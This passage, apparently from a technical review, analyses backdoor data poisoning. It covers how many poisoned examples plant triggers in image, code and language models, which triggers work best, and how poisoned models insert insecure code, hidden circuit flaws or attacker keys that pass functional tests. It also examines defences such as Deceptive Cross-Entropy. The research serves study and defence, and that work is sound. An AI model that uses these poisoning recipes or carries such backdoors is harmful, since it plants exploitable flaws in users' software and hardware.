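| 0, rule learned | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In the third row, the network has fitted the frog picture by its own details, and the patch has no effect on other pictures. In the fourth, the network has learned the whole rule from a single example, as in the one-poison attacks of Peinemann and colleagues. Both cases have the same memorisation score, so only the influence score distinguishes them. A rare poisoned example can therefore be memorised, but a high memorisation score doesn't mean it is harmless.

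A clean-label poisoned image, such as a bird labelled "bird", gets a low score if the network can recognise the bird, whether or not a backdoor exists. Such images should behave like the examples in the table only if the attacker has altered them to be hard to classify.

No one has tested these predictions directly on poisoned images, but related measurements fit them. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) added a trigger to 100 MNIST zeros, relabelled them as ones, and used several approximate influence scores to find which training images mattered most for triggered test images. Every averaged score ranked the poisoned images above the clean ones on MNIST, but only three of the scores did so on a second dataset. Each poisoned image may contribute little once the model has learned the rule, but it still contributes more than a clean image does.

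*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) examined the seven training images with the most influence on a randomly chosen test image. For flexible classifiers, many of the seven carried the trigger, but for more constrained ones they did not. This is consistent with the theory of leftover capacity, although a few test images are weak evidence.

Li and colleagues' defence gives stronger evidence that the network learns one rule shared by the poisoned images. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the defence unlearns only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. The other 4,500 stay in the training data with their false labels, and training continues to fit them, but the success rate of the BadNets attack still falls from 100% to 3%. Deleting the 500 images and retraining from scratch leaves the success rate at 100%, because the network learns the same rule from the remaining images. If the network had stored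 each poisoned image separately, unlearning a tenth of them should have had little effect on how it classified the rest.

Training on random 70% subsets to estimate the score on poisoned data also removes about 30% of the poison, so an attack with 100 poisoned images becomes one with about 70. If the attack's success rate is already falling steeply at that count, the estimated score will be higher than the true leave-one-out value.

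The score can also measure how much training on an example lowers the model's loss on it, instead of whether the model gets the label right. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) computed this version for images containing a digit that was rare in the training set, using 100 models trained on random 80% subsets. The average score was 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38. A loss-based score suits language models because there are often several acceptable next tokens. But it has no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can dominate the average.

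## Poisoning experiments on code models

As with image classifiers, a small share of poisoned training examples can plant a backdoor in a code model and leave its ordinary performance almost unchanged. How much we can infer from this about models that write programs depends on the task.

### What the models do

| Task | Model's output | What a successful attack achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying code, for example as defective or safe | One label | The attacker's label |
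| Searching code | A ranking of existing programs | A chosen program near the top |
| Summarising code | A sentence in English | The attacker's sentence |
| Translating or repairing code | A new version of the input program | A flaw in the new version |
| Writing code | The next few tokens or a whole program | An insecure suggestion or a flaw in the program |

Most of the best-known results concern tasks other than writing code. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) compares ten prominent papers. Three deal only with writing code, three combine writing or repairing code with other tasks, and four deal with searching, summarising or naming code. Only three of the ten attack a GPT-style model, which continues a text token by token as today's coding assistants do.

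Attacks on code classifiers seem to succeed about as often as attacks on image classifiers. Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 98% for CodePoisoner, which attacks models that detect defects, recognise programs that do the same thing, and repair bugs. One attack on code search models, which requires the attacker to control training, succeeded more than 90% of the time on Python and more than 80% on Java.

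Summarisation models write one token at a time, but the attacker's sentence can be the same for every program, so it is rather like an extra class label. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, used such a sentence to poison three models that describe Java functions. Twenty poisoned examples among 300,000 gave a success rate above 80%, and 20 among 454,451 still planted a backdoor. To their knowledge, nobody had tested poison rates below 0.1% on code models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a success rate of 100% in every configuration at a poison rate of 1%, so experiments at that rate may reveal little about how much poison an attacker needs.

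The number of examples per training step also mattered. At a poison rate of 0.05%, the attack on one of the models that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested had a success rate above 30% when each step used a single example, and zero when steps used more. This fits the gradient arithmetic for images, because a poisoned example that is alone in its batch determines the whole update. But larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, which could explain part of the difference.

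Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues (2024), who put common security weaknesses into the fine-tuning data of three models that turn English into Python. With less than 3% of the data poisoned, up to 41% of the generated code was vulnerable. The result depended on the model and the poison rate but not on the kind of weakness.

### The first attack on code completion

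Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, carried out the first attack on code completion, the code editor feature that suggests how to continue a line. One of the two models they tested was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. The other was Pythia, an older kind of neural network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories (collections of a project's files) from GitHub.

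The attacks were designed to make the model's top suggestion an insecure one: a weak encryption mode, an obsolete version of a protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. An untargeted attack is meant to change the suggestion for everyone, while a targeted attack is meant to change it only in files from a chosen repository, which the model identifies from text typical of that project. Most attacks used 800 to 2,400 poisoned files, but the targeted attacks on GPT-2's training data used 6,000.

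The table shows how often the insecure choice was the top suggestion when the attacker could only add files to the training data. The "before" column gives the rate for the clean model.

| Model and insecure choice | Before | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, chosen repositories | Targeted attack, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, protocol version | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
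| GPT-2, password rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, protocol version | 0.0% | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

The untargeted attacks on GPT-2 were about as successful as attacks on image classifiers, even though GPT-2 trained on the data only once. Many passes over the poisoned data are therefore not necessary. Pythia trained for 30 epochs and was mostly harder to attack, but the two models differ in too many other ways to determine why.

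The targeted attacks on GPT-2 were weaker and also affected many files outside the chosen repositories. Attackers who could fine-tune the model themselves had more precise control, making the insecure choice the top suggestion about 70% to 74% of the time in the chosen repositories and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. The table's figures for targeted attacks come from only three repositories per insecure choice, which may be why Pythia's 96.7% looks like an outlier.

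Poisoning hardly changed clean accuracy. The correct completion was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before poisoning and 92.6% to 92.9% afterwards. But in a narrower test, where Schuster and colleagues asked the models for other items from the same two security libraries, average accuracy fell from 41% to 29% for one library and from 60% to 50% for the other. BadNets had a similar side effect on ordinary speed-limit signs.

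These experiments are still fairly close to image classification. For the encryption mode and the protocol version, Schuster and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to items that the library offers, and the model then ranked that short list. The attack therefore only had to change one choice at one position, rather than produce a flaw of several lines inside a longer program.

### Triggers, flaws and clean quality

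Triggers for code models have to be valid code or plausible text, because a careless insertion can break a program. Hussain and colleagues distinguish triggers in text, such as a comment or a request in English, from triggers in the code itself. Some code triggers only rename an identifier, while others add statements. Schuster and colleagues made sure their poisoned files were syntactically valid Python but did not require the code to work, because training never runs it.

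A trigger can also be something programmers write anyway. In the attacks on code completion, the trigger is the point in a program where a developer has to choose a setting such as an encryption mode. The attacker needs no access to the input at the time of use, so the attack is more practical than one that requires sticking a note on a stop sign. But this kind of trigger also makes the backdoor easier to find, because a test set with enough security-related code would contain the trigger and could reveal an untargeted attack.

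Wang, Yang and colleagues found that triggers made of rare tokens succeed more often and go off by accident less often, as one would expect from the theory of unused directions. Researchers have also designed stealthier attacks, but Chen and colleagues say these generally succeed less often than attacks with fixed triggers.

Success means something different as well. For a classifier, the whole output has to be the attacker's label. For a model that writes code, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, count a success whenever the attacker's flaw appears somewhere in the output:

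$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{flaw} \subseteq M(x_i)\big]$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the program that the model writes for the triggered input $x_i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the program contains the flaw and 0 otherwise. The rest of the program can vary freely and need not even work, so this is much easier than reproducing a long text exactly.

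Clean accuracy also needs a substitute, because many different programs can solve the same task. A common one is BLEU, which measures how many of a program's sequences of one to four tokens also occur in a reference solution. Suppose a program of 58 tokens matches its reference except for one insecure token in the middle. The matching shares are 57/58, 55/57, 53/56 and 51/55, and their geometric mean gives a BLEU score of about 96 out of 100. The unpoisoned models that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 54 and 76. A small flaw that leaked into ordinary outputs would therefore barely lower a model's BLEU score.

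The other common measure is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes a set of tests. Unlike BLEU, it measures whether the program works, but it misses flaws that don't change the behaviour being tested.

### Dose and response

Yang, Zhou and colleagues varied the poison rate for five models and three tasks. In two tasks, the model writes short programs with database queries from English descriptions, using Python in one task and Java in the other. Each has 1,600 training examples, and the flaw the attacker tries to introduce lets whoever supplies the query's input manipulate the query. In the third task, which has 46,680 training examples, the model repairs buggy Java code, and the flaw is an endless loop.

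The table gives attack success rates for the Python task, where the trigger is one inserted word, and for the repair task, where the trigger is a changed function name. The number of poisoned examples is in brackets.

| Model | Python, 1% (16) | Python, 2% (32) | Python, 5% (80) | Repair, 0.1% (47) | Repair, 0.5% (233) | Repair, 1% (467) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1% | 1% | 18% | 61% | 87% | 91% |
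| GraphCodeBERT | 2% | 12% | 15% | 71% | 91% | 89% |
| CodeGen-350M | 45% | 87% | 90% | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| CodeT5 | 58% | 92% | 97% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| CodeT5+ | 62% | 91% | 98% | 1% | 99% | 98% |

CodeGen-350M is the model most relevant to present-day coding assistants, because it only continues a text. CodeT5 also writes token by token, but a separate part of the network first reads the whole input. On the Python task, the attack on CodeGen succeeded nearly half the time with 16 poisoned examples and 90% of the time with 80. Poisoning did not noticeably lower CodeGen's BLEU score, which was 73.9 after clean training and between 73.6 and 75.6 after poisoning, across all three triggers and poison rates.

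CodeGen's backdoor was far stronger at 0.1% on the repair task than at 1% on the Python task, so the table's results from 0.1% to 5% cannot be read as one curve. The repair task had more poisoned examples, 47 against 16, but training went through them only twice, compared with 20 times for the Python task. The model therefore processed poisoned examples about 93 times on the repair task and 320 times on the Python task, yet the repair task produced the stronger backdoor. The two cases also differ in trigger, flaw and task, and the experiment cannot show which of these was responsible.

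The choice of trigger alone can greatly affect an attack's success. With 47 poisoned repair examples, a changed function name almost never worked as a trigger on CodeT5, while an added statement with no effect on the program had a success rate of 91%. The corresponding rates for CodeT5+ were 1% and 87%. A minimum amount of poison therefore applies to a particular combination of model, task and trigger, and CodeT5's near-zero rate with the function-name trigger does not show that the model resists backdoors in general.

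More poison did not always help the attacker either. When the trigger was several inserted words on the Python task, the attack on CodeBERT succeeded 16% of the time at a poison rate of 1%, 5% at 2% and 57% at 5%. The model's BLEU score dropped by 12 points at the 2% rate and partly recovered at 5%. The test set has only 200 programs and the listed settings include a single random seed, so the results at 2% may reflect an unlucky training run.

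Yang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models that do better on clean data are more vulnerable. Results on the Python task support this, since the three models with the highest BLEU scores were also much easier to attack. Results on the repair task do not, since GraphCodeBERT had the highest clean score and CodeGen the lowest, yet CodeGen was the easiest to attack with this trigger at the lowest poison rate.

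### Newer models and hardware code

Several recent experiments involve models that write hardware code, which describes a chip's circuits. In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) explain that chip designers may avoid cloud-based models to protect proprietary designs, and instead run smaller models that somebody else has fine-tuned. *SafeTune* (2026) considers designers who do their own fine-tuning on examples from public repositories, where an attacker can add poisoned pairs of requests and circuits but cannot interfere with training. A flaw matters more here than in most software because nobody can patch a chip after it leaves the factory.

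In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder to write circuits in the hardware language Verilog. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, 20 times as many as CodeGen-350M but still small by 2026 standards. They poisoned 5% of the roughly 12,000 training examples. The flaw they planted was a hidden storage element that could leak information without changing what the circuit does.

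Three kinds of trigger succeeded 82% to 94% of the time on a benchmark of 156 design tasks, averaging 89%. On a second benchmark of 56 tasks, the average was 93%. The flaw is two lines long, so a backdoor in a model of this size can reliably produce more than one wrong token. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained only an adapter, which confirms that an attacker doesn't need the victim to retrain the whole network.

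For Qwen2.5-Coder, the average success rate rose from 45.5% at a poison rate of 1% (roughly 120 poisoned examples) to 92.1% at 5% (roughly 600) and 97.0% at 10% (roughly 1,200). CodeGen had the same success rate on the Python task at a 1% poison rate, which meant only 16 examples. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that the match is weak evidence about whether success depends on the poison rate or the number of poisoned examples.

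Larger models were easier to attack. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the attack's average success rate rose from 78.6% for the version with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% for the one with 14 billion. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the versions share a design and had the same fine-tuning. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise the backdoor. Larger models also wrote more circuits that passed the tests, so they may learn everything in the fine-tuning data better, including the attacker's rule.

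Functional tests did not expose the flaw. The clean version of Qwen2.5-Coder passed the tests on 41.7% of the tasks in the larger benchmark. The poisoned versions averaged 45.9%, even though their prompts contained the trigger and most of the resulting circuits contained the flaw. Poisoned versions of the other two models scored within a point of their clean baselines. The comparison used ordinary prompts for the clean models and triggered prompts for the poisoned ones, so it shows that flawed circuits can pass the tests. It did not measure whether the poisoned models still write equally good circuits for ordinary prompts.

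## How language and code models memorise poison during fine-tuning

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested their code models on held-out inputs after each epoch of fine-tuning to see when the models learned the backdoor. On the Python task, with several inserted words as the trigger, the attack barely worked at first, but its success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs. The BLEU score on clean inputs stayed flat throughout. The bug-repair models followed the same pattern. Yang, Zhou and colleagues call this early learning, in which a model first picks up the patterns that most training examples share and only later becomes sensitive to the trigger.

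The image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained seemed to do the opposite. For most attacks, their loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, well before they had learned the clean images.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Part of the difference comes from counting in epochs. The Python training set contained 80 poisoned examples, so three epochs exposed the model to poisoned examples 240 times. Li and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned images, so two epochs gave 10,000 exposures. By this count, the code models needed about a fortieth as many exposures.

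Pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues give a reason to count the training steps that include poison. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, but models needed more of them when each batch contained a higher share of poison. Souly and colleagues therefore suspect that the number of steps with poison matters too. Counting steps also makes the code models appear to memorise poison quickly. They trained on 12 examples at a time, so three epochs took 400 steps, of which about 185 would have included poison. Two epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 take about 780 steps, nearly all with poison.

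The two groups also measured different things. Training loss falls gradually, but an attack on a code model succeeds only when the flaw appears in the output. Suppose a model always writes the most probable token, and training raises the probability of the flaw's first token from 0.001 to 0.4, while the ordinary token has the other 0.6. The loss on the flaw's token drops from 6.9 to 0.9, but the attack success rate is still zero. Slightly more training pushes the probability past 0.5, and the success rate rises sharply. The success rate can therefore jump suddenly even if the model has been learning the flaw steadily from the first step. Separate loss curves for poisoned and clean programs would show whether the learning was sudden or steady, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues report only BLEU and attack success.

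The models also had different starting points. The code models had been pretrained on large amounts of code, and their flat BLEU scores suggest they had little left to learn about the clean task after the first epoch. Li and colleagues' networks had to learn the clean task and the backdoor in the same training run.

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained classifier on poisoned CIFAR-10 images at a low learning rate. With a patch as the trigger, clean accuracy was high and attack success low for the first few epochs, so the classifier learned the normal task before the backdoor, as the code models did. They note that this seems to contradict Li and colleagues and suggest that pretraining makes the normal features easier to learn. Their learning rate was also lower, so the experiment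 doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the result did not hold when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image, where neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate prevented the backdoor.

Text classifiers don't all learn in the same order either. Zhu, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and found that it became accurate on clean text before the backdoor worked. To check whether triggers had anything to do with this order, they mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items to be classified by topic. Accuracy on the reviews was 93.7% after one epoch and 95.0% after ten, while accuracy on the news items was 83.9% after one and 92.8% after ten. The model learned the rarer task more slowly even without poisoned data. This supports the idea that models learn backdoors late when poisoned examples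 are rare, whatever the trigger looks like.

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the reverse order for BERT, a similar model, on the same kind of dataset. They split the function the model computes into a low-frequency part, which changes slowly as the input changes, and a high-frequency part, which changes sharply. Neural networks tend to fit low frequencies first. The backdoor was almost entirely low-frequency, and the model's error on it fell much faster than its error on clean text. But every triggered text in this experiment had the same target label, and a function with a constant output has no high frequencies, so the explanation may not extend to a code model, which has to fit a flaw into a different program each time.

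A model's confidence is harder to interpret. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, fine-tuned BERT for three epochs with a 20% poison rate and found that most poisoned examples had high average confidence. Their preferred measure averages $1/(1-p)$ over the epochs, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. An example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.999 scores 335, while one with 0.98 in all three epochs scores only 50. A high score can therefore mean that the model became extremely sure of an example late in training, so the measure is useful for finding poison but is weak evidence of which examples the model learned first.

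The conflict looks much smaller than it first appears. A pretrained image or text model given few poisoned examples will probably learn the clean task before the backdoor. A network trained from random weights on thousands of images with the same patch will probably learn the patch first. No experiment has yet varied pretraining, poison count and type of data separately while tracking both loss and attack success.

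### The argument from unbounded gradients

Yang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the later rise to cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled token, the derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. A model that has not learned the backdoor gives the attacker's flaw a tiny probability, so the derivative is very large in magnitude. They think training then concentrates increasingly on the poisoned examples until the model overfits to the trigger.

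The derivative is correct, but training does not adjust $p$ directly. The network's last layer gives each possible token $j$ a score $z_j$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For the labelled token, the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = p - 1$$

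The factor $1/p$ cancels in the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For any token $j$, this gradient is $p_j - y_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the labelled token and 0 for the others. Its size therefore never exceeds 1, even though the loss has no upper limit. A flaw with a probability of 0.0001 produces a gradient of size 0.9999 at its logit, hardly more than the 0.99 for a flaw with a probability of 0.01.

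Cross-entropy could still cause a delay without an unbounded gradient, because the gradient from each token shrinks as the model learns to predict it. Suppose the flaw takes up 3 of a program's 60 tokens and 5% of programs are poisoned, so that one token in 400 belongs to a flaw. While the model gives the other 399 tokens a probability of 0.5 each, their gradients total about 200 times the size of the flaw token's. Once their probability reaches 0.95, the total is only 20 times as large. The gradients from clean tokens also partly cancel out, as those from clean images do, while the gradients from flaw tokens all point the same way. The backdoor's share of the overall gradient would therefore grow as the model learns the clean task. This fits the measurements, though nobody has tested it on code models.

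### A loss that gives up on surprising tokens

The defence that Yang, Zhou and colleagues built on their explanation works very well in their tests. Their loss, Deceptive Cross-Entropy, replaces the model's predicted distribution $p$ with a blend of the prediction and the label:

$$p' = \alpha^{e} p + (1-\alpha^{e})\,y', \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i y'_i \log p'_i$$

Here $e$ is the epoch and $\alpha$ is slightly below 1, for example 0.99. The smoothed label $y'$ takes a little probability from the labelled token and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. Because $p'$ always contains some of the label, it can't get close to zero for the labelled token, even when the model assigns that token almost no probability. This caps the loss on such tokens, and the cap falls with each epoch.

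In terms of logits, the new loss does something more specific than bound a gradient that was already bounded. Leaving out the label smoothing, the pull on the labelled token's logit has the size

$$\frac{\alpha^{e}\,p(1-p)}{\alpha^{e}p + 1 - \alpha^{e}}$$

The table compares the two losses for $\alpha = 0.99$ and $e = 3$.

| Probability of the labelled token | Cross-entropy, derivative by probability | Cross-entropy, pull on the logit | New loss, pull on the logit |
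|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The two losses work almost identically on tokens that are already plausible to the model. For a token with a probability of one in ten thousand, cross-entropy still trains the model at full strength, while the new loss has almost no effect. Ordinary code is plausible to a pretrained model and an out-of-place flaw is very unlikely, so the new loss trains the model on the ordinary code but hardly at all on the flaw. This explanation also predicts that the model will learn less from unlikely tokens in clean code, such as the name of an unfamiliar function.

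With the new loss, CodeGen-350M's average attack success rate over the Python, Java and repair tasks fell from 93.0% to 0%, and its average BLEU score fell from 69.0 to 68.0. The trigger was a single word in the Python and Java tasks and a changed function name in the repair task. BLEU dropped by 2.0 points on the Python task and 1.5 on the Java task but rose slightly on the repair task. In the epoch-by-epoch test on the Python task, attack success stayed at zero for all 20 epochs, so the new loss prevented the backdoor from forming during that period rather than delaying it.

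The new loss also cut the attack's success rate on the Python task from 90% or more to zero for three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. On a larger dataset of 15,800 training examples, it cut the attack's success rate on CodeLlama-7B from 63.4% to 1.2% on one set of test problems. The model's Pass@1 score on those problems was 32.9% after training on clean data, 26.8% after training on poisoned data, and 31.7% after training on poisoned data with the new loss. These scores are better evidence than BLEU that the defence leaves the model useful.

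The method's results depend on its settings. On the Python task, a higher $\alpha$ raised both the BLEU score and the attack success rate, and training without label smoothing reduced the BLEU score to zero. The defence also relies on the pretrained model assigning the flaw a low probability. All of the flaws tested here were unusual code, but a common insecure setting might start with a high enough probability for the model to learn it even with the new loss.

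### Memorising a random string

A model learns a flaw of a few tokens more easily than a long text with no pattern. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, a 2025 study by Google DeepMind, tested how much random text a poisoned model can reproduce exactly. It fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on 1,000 coding examples. A fifth of these were copies of one poisoned example, whose answer was a short encryption program with a key of random characters. A model that always writes the attacker's key would let the attacker decrypt whatever the victim encrypts with that program.

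The researchers trained only an adapter and varied its rank, which limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change a layer. Training ran for up to 100 epochs, or 20,000 passes over the poisoned answer. The table shows how many characters of the key the model reproduced when it always chose the most probable token.

| Length of key | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
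|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 32 | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 24 |

The model reproduced the 100-character key in full at the two highest ranks, but never more than 6% of the longer keys. Higher ranks mostly helped, as expected if the adapter's capacity limits what it can store, but the zero for the shortest key at rank 16 suggests that single training runs can fail. Zhu, Qin and colleagues found a related effect in text classifiers. When they forced all of an adapter's changes through a bottleneck of 4 numbers instead of 32, the success rate of one attack fell from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

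The DeepMind researchers argue that random sampling could still produce the longer keys, because the model's perplexity on some of the poisoned answers was low. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 1 means that the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 1. The lowest perplexity for the 1,000-character key was 1.12. At that value, even an answer of only 300 tokens would have a probability of $1.12^{-300}$, or about 2 in $10^{15}$. For the 10,000-character key, the reported perplexities at the higher ranks are in the tens of millions. The experiment therefore shows exact reproduction of 100 random characters, but little beyond that.

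The model tied the key closely to the wording of the request. A rephrased request for the same program produced different code without the key, and no part of the key appeared in answers to the held-out prompts. Such a backdoor is hard to find by testing but useless to the attacker unless the victim types the exact prompt.

Further fine-tuning on benign coding examples erased the keys. The models reproduced none of the keys' characters, and perplexity on the poisoned answers rose from near 1 in the successful cases to about 800 or more. Perplexities this high mean that the model assigned the answers very low probability, so the forgetting is not just an artefact of an exact-match test, which a key fails if one character is wrong. The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, noting that their success measure was stricter and their poisoned prompt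 was unlike the benign data. Neither difference explains why benign training erased the key so completely, and the result may not generalise beyond the one small model tested.

Whether this counts as memorisation depends on whether we consider each copy separately or all of them together. Deleting one of the 200 identical copies would change nothing, so each copy has a score of about zero by Feldman and Zhang's definition. Deleting all of them would leave the model with no way to guess the key, so the model memorised the group as a whole.

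### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean examples can strengthen the effect of poison, although one would expect them to dilute it. They showed this with the same experimental design in an image classifier and in language models.

For the image experiment, they first trained a small network on correctly labelled handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on poisoned data. The poison was 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The fine-tuning data also included 2,000 correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested whether the patch would make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, even though none of those digits had carried the patch in training.

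With only this data, the network misread 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7. After Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, that rate rose to 60.5%, while the network misread at most 0.3% of the same digits without the patch. Each figure is an average over 20 runs. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times with the added digits and about 38 times without them. Adding 9,000 more examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered more than the amount.

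Without the clean digits, however, the network also labelled 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned that these digits are sevens, which an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed. With the clean digits included, only the patch could account for the false labels. The clean pictures in the three-pixel classifier help the attacker in the same way.

For the main language experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers. Every prompt contained a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The resulting lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on these lists. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs show no sign of it.

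A model trained on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German, so the poison had no visible effect. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. After training on both sets, the model answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if they contained the trigger name, but never did so for other names.

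Adding clean data also adds training steps, so further runs controlled for training length. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all or none of them were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. In a second set of runs, the rate rose and fell again but averaged only 36.7% with 30% poisoned, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

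The model did not need to store individual lists. Three runs that trained once on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists reached 84.0%, while two sets of runs that trained ten times on a tenth as many lists, for nearly the same number of steps, reached 72.0% and 76.7%. The model must therefore have learned a rule that many examples share, as image classifiers do with a patch.

A minimum amount of poison was still needed. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 gave a rate of 18.0% and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, training with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced no German, while some runs with batches of 128 or 256 did. The effect appeared at roughly one poisoned list per batch. Below that level, adding clean data weakened the backdoor, as one would expect from dilution.

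The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird's name, each containing the trigger and answered with an obsolete 19th-century name. Adding 20,000 similar requests answered with bird names still in use raised the share of triggered answers in the style of a 19th-century person from 8.1% to 71.9%. The AI judge that rated the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 positive verdicts from runs with a model other than Qwen3-8B, only 55.5% of the answers showed a coherent persona.

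In a third setting, the poisoned answers exploited how a task was scored, under instructions that asked the model to care only about passing. Under those instructions, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful after training on poison alone, and 15.7% were harmful when 80% of the training examples were clean. The rate before this training was 4.3%, so the effect is much smaller here. A dataset of risky financial advice didn't show the effect. The poison alone made the model misbehave, and adding clean data only confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger.

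Most poisoned datasets for code models already contain many clean examples of the same task. At a poison rate of 5%, there are 19 clean examples for every poisoned one, so adding more may do little. The finding matters more for anyone who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone, since the test could miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

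### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model in which each training example has up to two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Poisoned examples have both features and show the trait with strength $\theta$, while clean examples have only the task and don't show the trait. Training determines how much of the trait is attributed to the task, $b_{\text{task}}$, and how much to the trigger, $b_{\text{trig}}$.

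They use ridge regression, which minimises squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. On average over the noise, the quantity to minimise is

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task. The last two terms are the penalty. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task shapes the whole prompt and answer while the trigger is a single name. A small coefficient on the larger feature is enough to explain the trait, so it incurs a smaller penalty.

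Let $r = \theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}$ be the part of the trait that remains unexplained. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$(a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = n_p\,r, \qquad c\,b_{\text{trig}} = n_p\,r$$

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the trigger gets $(a + q\,n_c)/c$ times as much of the trait as the task does. Clean data increases this ratio by making it costly to attribute the trait to the task. Solving for the trigger's share of the whole trait gives

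$$L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Ordinary questions contain the trigger name but not the number task, so only this share affects the answers. The table gives this share for 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data ($q = 1$), using the values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger | Not learned |
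|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 36.6% | 11.0% |
| 5,000 | 18.6% | 62.6% | 18.8% |
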